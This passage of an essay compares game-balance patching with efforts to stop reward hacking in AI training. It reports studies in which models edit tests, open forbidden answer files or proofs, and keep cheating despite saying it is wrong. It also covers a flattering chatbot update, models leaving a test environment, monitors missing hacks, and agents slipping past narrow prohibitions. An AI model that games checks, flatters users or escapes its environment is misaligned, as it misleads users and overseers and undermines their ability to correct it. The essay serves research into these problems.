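Suits also described three kinds of people who spoil games, as The Marginalian (2026) summarises them. Triflers accept the rules but not the goal, cheats accept the goal but not the rules, and spoilsports accept neither. A player who chops down the same forest forever is none of these, because they want to win and obey every rule. On Suits's account they are playing properly, so he can't explain why Johnson thought something had gone wrong.

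Fred D'Agostino tried to fill this gap in 1981 by arguing that a game also has an *ethos*, a set of unofficial, implicit conventions about how its rules apply in practice. In football, players kick the ball out when someone is hurt, though no rule requires it. The Japanese agreement not to pick Akuma is one such convention. Sirlin writes that a few weak players do pick him at tournaments and usually lose anyway, which humiliates them and delights the crowd. *Formalism Conventionalized* (2019) argues that Suits's definition can survive if we add an account of how conventions pick out and adapt the rules.

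Critics object that a convention can be widespread and still be bad. The agreement not to play Old Sagat, for example, lets more characters succeed, but players have to give up a legal character who may not even be the best. An ethos can also discourage this kind of restraint. Nguyen argues in *The right way to play a game* that a game includes both written rules and norms about how to approach it, such as trying hard to win at a competitive game. He thinks some games require players to join a community and respond to its new strategies. In such a game, the ethos might require players to use the strongest legal strategy.

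An umpire can enforce a game's ethos where its written rules fall short, as happened in a baseball match in 1887. The rules forbade base runners to interfere with fielders. Reddy Mack of Louisville had just crossed home plate, so he was no longer a runner, and he blocked Brooklyn's catcher while a teammate ran home behind him. This was in effect a nearest unblocked strategy. The umpire called the teammate out anyway, because baseball is supposed to test running, batting, throwing and catching. Otherwise, the game might have become what the philosopher John Russell calls a "nine-inning-long wrestling match". The league didn't have to foresee Mack's trick for the umpire to stop it, and a rule against it followed later.

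A program that checks whether tests pass can't make a decision like the umpire's. It rewards whatever passes. A language model acting as judge can consider the purpose of the task, but Wu and Tang's judge only reduced hacking and didn't eliminate it.

### Do models share the ethos?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about cheating, fair play and what people mean by honest work. They might therefore have learned the ethos of fair play, which would make them quite different from a system that only searches for the highest score.

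They recognise cheating. In 97% of the 467 cheating attempts that Ozer and Nti recorded, the model's reasoning showed that it had noticed the conflict between the test and the specification. In about a third, the model called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of the programming attempts, although it had turned down the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas, such as whether to mark a failing test as skipped. When Ozer and Nti asked it to imagine having human impulses, it still refused every time, nearly always for moral reasons such as honesty or harm to others.

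The problem may be smaller than those attempts suggest, because their instructions conflicted. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 attempts, but it clearly explained the conflict in 70 of them and asked for someone to correct the test. A colleague who did that would seem confused about the job rather than dishonest.

Phan and colleagues designed CheatBench to avoid this ambiguity. Success looks possible in their tasks, and the setting makes clear that the agent should do its own work, but the instructions usually don't list what is forbidden. In one task, an agent has to locate a photograph from visual clues alone, but the picture's data includes a pointer to a file containing the coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating if it opens the file, but not if it only notices the pointer. The average cheating rate across ten kinds of task ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. The rate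 was 47% for GPT-6 Astra and 46% for Claude Fable 5.1, though both have newer versions that the September 2026 study didn't cover.

In another task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who was assessing its ability. After seven rejected designs, it found a colleague's submission. It wrote that using the work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, then opened the file in its next action. A model can therefore correctly judge that it shouldn't do something and still do it.

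Some models do show restraint, but it varies by task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated on Ozer and Nti's tasks or on CheatBench's software tasks, yet it opened a forbidden proof in 62% of CheatBench's mathematics attempts. Models also respond to what they take the ethos to be. In an earlier version of the chess task, the instruction was to beat the best chess algorithms. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence so that the instruction was to demonstrate chess ability against other players, and cheating fell sharply.

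Some models cheat less when told that a human will check their work. When Ozer and Nti added a note that a human auditor would review every change, Kimi's cheating fell from 57 of 60 attempts to 26, and GPT-5.6's fell from 97% to 75%. DeepSeek's and Qwen's hardly changed. Across the five models in the original plan, the effect was too uncertain to pass the preregistered statistical test.

Better scores on these benchmarks wouldn't settle how far an ethos restrains a model in training, because training can also change the ethos. A chess player who wins a prize by cheating may still feel bad about it, but rewarding a model thousands of times for cheating makes it cheat more and may weaken whatever restraint it had. The effect of inoculation prompting suggests that a model's understanding of what its trainers allow affects what it learns from a hack, but the prompting didn't stop the hacking.

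A more decisive experiment would start with a model that rarely cheats and train it on tasks with several exploits, penalising only one. Ward and colleagues used this kind of training on a small model that had first learned from examples that included cheating, so their experiment is a poor test of whether existing restraint would hold. If a model that rarely cheats also avoided the unpenalised exploits, it would be applying the penalty to cheating in general, as players do when they follow the spirit of a game. If it moved to the next exploit about as quickly as Ward and colleagues' model did, its knowledge of what people mean by cheating would be having little effect on its behaviour. Researchers would also need to include exploits unlike any in its earlier training and repeat the test after much longer training, since restraint that lasts for a hundred training steps may not last for ten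 thousand.

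## Where the game analogy breaks down: visibility, stakes and purpose

Players and models respond to patches differently, and game studios and AI trainers also write patches under different conditions. A studio usually finds out about an exploit sooner than a trainer does, controls more of the environment where the exploit happens, and can often tolerate the consequences for a while.

### Who notices

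When a strategy wins too often in a popular game, the people who lose to it complain, other players copy it or post videos of it, and its win rate climbs. Riot Games follows player feedback as well as win and pick rates, according to its *Wild Rift /dev*, because a game can be technically balanced and still frustrating. Outsiders can also track how play changes. *Characterizing disruptions in online* (2022) used more than 53 million public matches of Dota 2, a team game similar to League of Legends, and found that bigger patches were associated with bigger changes in how people played.

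A player can keep an exploit secret before a tournament, but using it there usually reveals it. A reward hack, however, has no losing opponent to complain about it. If a coding model edits a test to make its code pass, its score goes up, and the trainer may be watching only the score.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrates this with an imaginary software company. An executive pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers have as many problems as before. Wentworth thinks training on human feedback does much the same thing. It fixes some problems but also favours those that people overlook, so the ones that remain are harder to see. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had roughly this effect.

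In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This probably helped weaken the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery. Tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update.

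Players usually dislike facing an exploit, but the user being flattered, who is best placed to notice the problem, may enjoy it. Even so, OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Wide use had exposed in two days a problem that the tests missed, as often happens after a game launches.

Trainers have a big advantage of their own because they can record every attempt and read it later. They can also repeat a training run with one thing changed, as Google did when it compared runs with and without access to the model's reasoning. Wizards of the Coast cannot replay a Standard season without one of its bans.

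At a minute each, one person would need more than 400 hours to read the 25,000 or so attempts in a single step of Xiaomi's training. Trainers therefore leave most of the reading to monitors, which miss some kinds of hacks. Repeating a large run can also cost millions of dollars. I expect a trainer to be worse than a game studio at noticing a hack nobody has thought of, but much better at investigating one that somebody already suspects.

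### Who wrote the world

Firaxis could stop endless forest-chopping because it had written the rule that rewarded it. Smogon had less control over Baton Pass because it runs Pokémon competitions but doesn't write the games. It couldn't change how the move worked, only restrict who used it, which is probably one reason Baton Pass produced so many close variants.

The trainer of an AI agent is often in Smogon's position. An agent with tools can use websites, databases and programs that its trainer didn't write. Suppose an agent that books travel discovers that an airline's website accepts a discount code meant for staff. The trainer can't repair the website, so a mechanism patch isn't possible. The trainer can only apply a narrow patch, by forbidding the agent to use the code, or block the agent's access to the website.

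Developers can train models in a closed environment, as Xiaomi did when it cut its coding environments off from the outside network. However, customers want agents that can work outside such an environment, and the isolation may be incomplete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI models left their test environment in July 2026 to look for answers.

Developers also see less of what happens in other people's systems. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate requests into one session. It couldn't tell whether a financial trade ordered by an agent took place, and it might not know if a customer had someone checking the agent's work.

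Studios don't control everything either, since they can't stop someone from buying a controller with turbo buttons. But most game exploits happen inside code that the studio can change. The AI case gets harder as agents get more access to the outside world, much of which their developers can't change.

### When a mistake can wait

Wizards of the Coast repeatedly decided against bans in Standard in 2026 before banning cards in August. *Banned and Restricted February 9 2026* (Klomparens, 2026) reported that decks with Badgermole Cub made up about 40% of the field on the first day of a Pro Tour but won less than half of their matches against other decks. This suggested that players were still adapting, so Wizards waited. Wizards of the Coast's *Banned and Restricted May 18 2026* reported that Prowess made up 30.5% of the field at another Pro Tour and also won slightly under half of its matches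 against other decks. Both families of decks were still at the top in *Banned and Restricted June 29 2026*, but Wizards again made no changes to Standard.

Wizards could accept this because the worst likely result was a few dull months. It had decided that it didn't have enough chances to act the year before, so it scheduled seven announcements for 2026 and could correct a mistake at the next one. Riot took a different precaution with League of Legends by having professionals play on the previous patch. This gave Riot an extra week to fix anything badly overpowered or broken before it affected a professional match (*Ask Riot Pro Patches and Riven Balance*, 2017).

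The programmers in Yudkowsky's story about the happiness-seeking AI could also keep making corrections until the AI became able to stop them. Arbital assumes, for the sake of argument, that until then they notice each plan before the AI carries it out and that the AI doesn't successfully deceive them. A new way for the AI to produce happiness would matter much less if the programmers could still add a penalty for it.

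Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI system's prohibitions have a 90% chance of holding at each of 20 upgrades. On average, they will fail twice. If the developer can repair each failure, the harm is limited to what happens before the repairs. But if the first failure puts the system beyond correction, the developer has an 88% chance of losing control of it at some point during the 20 upgrades.

If every failure were recoverable, trainers could still expect exploits to keep coming back, but they would have much less reason to fear a final catastrophe. Recovering from a failure takes more than restoring the model, however. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions late on the Sunday and began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o on the Monday, which took about 24 hours. That removed the flattery, but it couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice. A developer who publishes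 a model's weights for anyone to download can't even withdraw the model.

People also have to notice a failure before they can repair it. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test wouldn't have revealed the damage the lead did to people, because it took decades of widespread use to appear. Removing the lead later didn't help the people it had already harmed.

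Wentworth argues that humanity probably survives if people can see problems with AI and keep fixing them, so anyone worried about extinction should concentrate on the situations where this fails. In *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds*, Beren (2022) objects that people's choices now can strongly affect which situation they end up in. This seems right to me. For instance, a developer who limits what an agent can reach makes failures more likely to be small enough to repair.

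It is less clear how far this can go. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) seriously considers starting with an AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully improving it until it accepts correction fully. But it warns that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

Games provide no evidence about the last step of Yudkowsky's argument, because a Magic deck cannot stop Wizards from banning it. They are a better guide to today's AI systems, which developers can usually still retrain or replace.

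### What the patch is for

A trainer who penalises a hack wants it to stop, whereas a studio often changes a game because it wants the game to keep changing. Greg Street, then design director at Riot, told Michael Johnson in *League Of Legends' Greg 'Ghostcrawler' Street Talks Balance* that "Evolution is one of our design values". His example was masteries, a set of bonuses that League players chose. Players had worked out which choices were best, and nearly everyone looked them up. Riot redesigned the system because players had nothing left to decide, even though nobody was cheating or ruining anyone else's match.

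Street rejected deliberately making tanks dominant for a while and then assassins, because players would learn that it wasn't worth mastering anything if Riot was going to reshuffle the game anyway. Burgun goes further and argues that patches should bring a game closer to completion. In his view, constant change can act as an "iron lung" for games without enough depth to survive on their own. He adds that the better a game already is, the more likely another change is to make it worse.

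Dota 2 shows how hard it is to find the right pace for patches. PC Gamer's *Dota 2's new rapid update schedule is a positive step* welcomed faster updates because players lost enthusiasm during the long waits between patches. Valve, the developer, then released a patch every two weeks. GosuGamers' *Dota 2 patch durations through the ages* reports that the schedule started well, but the changes began to feel too quick, some arrived between tournaments, and Valve dropped it after a backlash. By early 2025 players were complaining about the lack of a new patch, although esports.gg's *Dota 2 needs a new patch the community complains in unison* (2025) reported that the game had peaked at nearly 720,000 players within the past month.

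In *Retention vs. Excitement*, Liu, Samiee and Zhang (2025) studied how player numbers changed after Dota 2 patches from 2012 to 2024, adjusting for seasonal variation. They used ChatGPT-4o-mini to sort the patches by type and complexity. Complex patches raised activity immediately but risked reducing long-term retention. An earlier analysis, *Too much Patching?* (2025), found that major patches raised player numbers while frequent minor ones lowered them. Match viewership fell after a patch and then recovered, perhaps because viewers had left to play.

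These results fit the idea that studios can benefit from upsetting the metagame, but they don't prove it. Valve chooses when to release a patch, and a big one usually brings new content and publicity along with balance changes. We also can't tell from total player numbers whether the same people stayed or new ones replaced them. A rise in player numbers after a patch doesn't mean players were pleased to find a new dominant strategy, since they may just have wanted to try the changes.

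A later survey by the same researchers, *A Dual Cognitive Appraisal of Esports Protocological Control* (2026), suggests why the benefit might fade. They showed each of 112 people one of eight sets of patch notes and asked how willing they were to adopt the update. The mental effort of dealing with a patch put people off, but less so if they were good at adapting their thinking. The survey was small and relied on what people said they would do.

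Some players suspect worse motives. Gfinity Esports' *The Patch Paradox* (2026) accuses developers of selling overpowered characters for easy money and weakening them once the excitement dies down. It is an opinion piece and provides no sales figures or internal documents as evidence.

Some studios release patches to keep a game changing as well as to fix exploits, so a long series of patches doesn't mean the earlier ones failed. Riot would release a League patch every two weeks even if nobody had found an exploit. The history of game patches therefore makes patching look less effective than it is, which is mildly encouraging for people who train AI models. But trainers have a stricter target. A Magic format can be healthy when one deck makes up 12% of the field, but a coding model that edits the tests in 12% of its attempts is a faulty product.

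AI companies' motives aren't always as simple as the trainer's, because the companies want people to enjoy their products. OpenAI released the sycophantic update because the users who tried it had responded well. A company may be slow to see a behavior as a flaw when its users like it.

### A chatbot, a coding agent and an agent with wide access

A chatbot's style is probably the training problem most like game balance. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) connects this increase to "Nerdy", a personality users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

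To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words. The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own answers as training examples helped reinforce it.

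OpenAI applied a mechanism patch by removing the reward, and it filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by the time OpenAI found the cause, so the company also applied a narrow patch, an instruction to suppress the goblins in its coding tool, Codex. A search of the training data also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A ban on goblins alone would have missed these creatures, although they were already in the data and weren't replacements for banned goblins.

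The game comparison works well with the goblins. Users and staff could see the problem. One goblin might be charming but dozens were annoying, so OpenAI had to make the kind of judgement a game designer makes about a popular character. It could also wait to fix the problem properly in a later model. The comparison is less reassuring about flattery, which users may enjoy while it harms them.

For a coding agent's tests, the game analogy is most useful for choosing a patch. The trainer wrote the environment and can often change the rule that rewards the hack, as Firaxis did with its forests. But a trainer who waits for complaints, as a studio can, may first hear about the problem from a customer whose software doesn't work. It makes more sense to look for hacks before training, as Xiaomi did with its hack agent. Most of the damage should be repairable, since programmers normally keep earlier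 versions of their code, but that won't restore a customer's lost data if nobody kept a copy.

The comparison is weakest for an autonomous agent with wide access. In Anthropic's sample, 80% of actions came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Many of these were probably minor, since Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and nearly half were in software engineering. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, so the proportions may be different now.

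A studio's routine of releasing something, watching what happens and patching it later could work for many reversible actions. For an irreversible action, the developer or the customer has to prevent the mistake, for example by requiring a person's approval or by not giving the agent access. Studios rarely face this problem, so their experience is little help in deciding which actions need approval. It does suggest distrusting a short list of forbidden actions. For instance, an agent that isn't allowed to delete customer records might still overwrite them with blanks.
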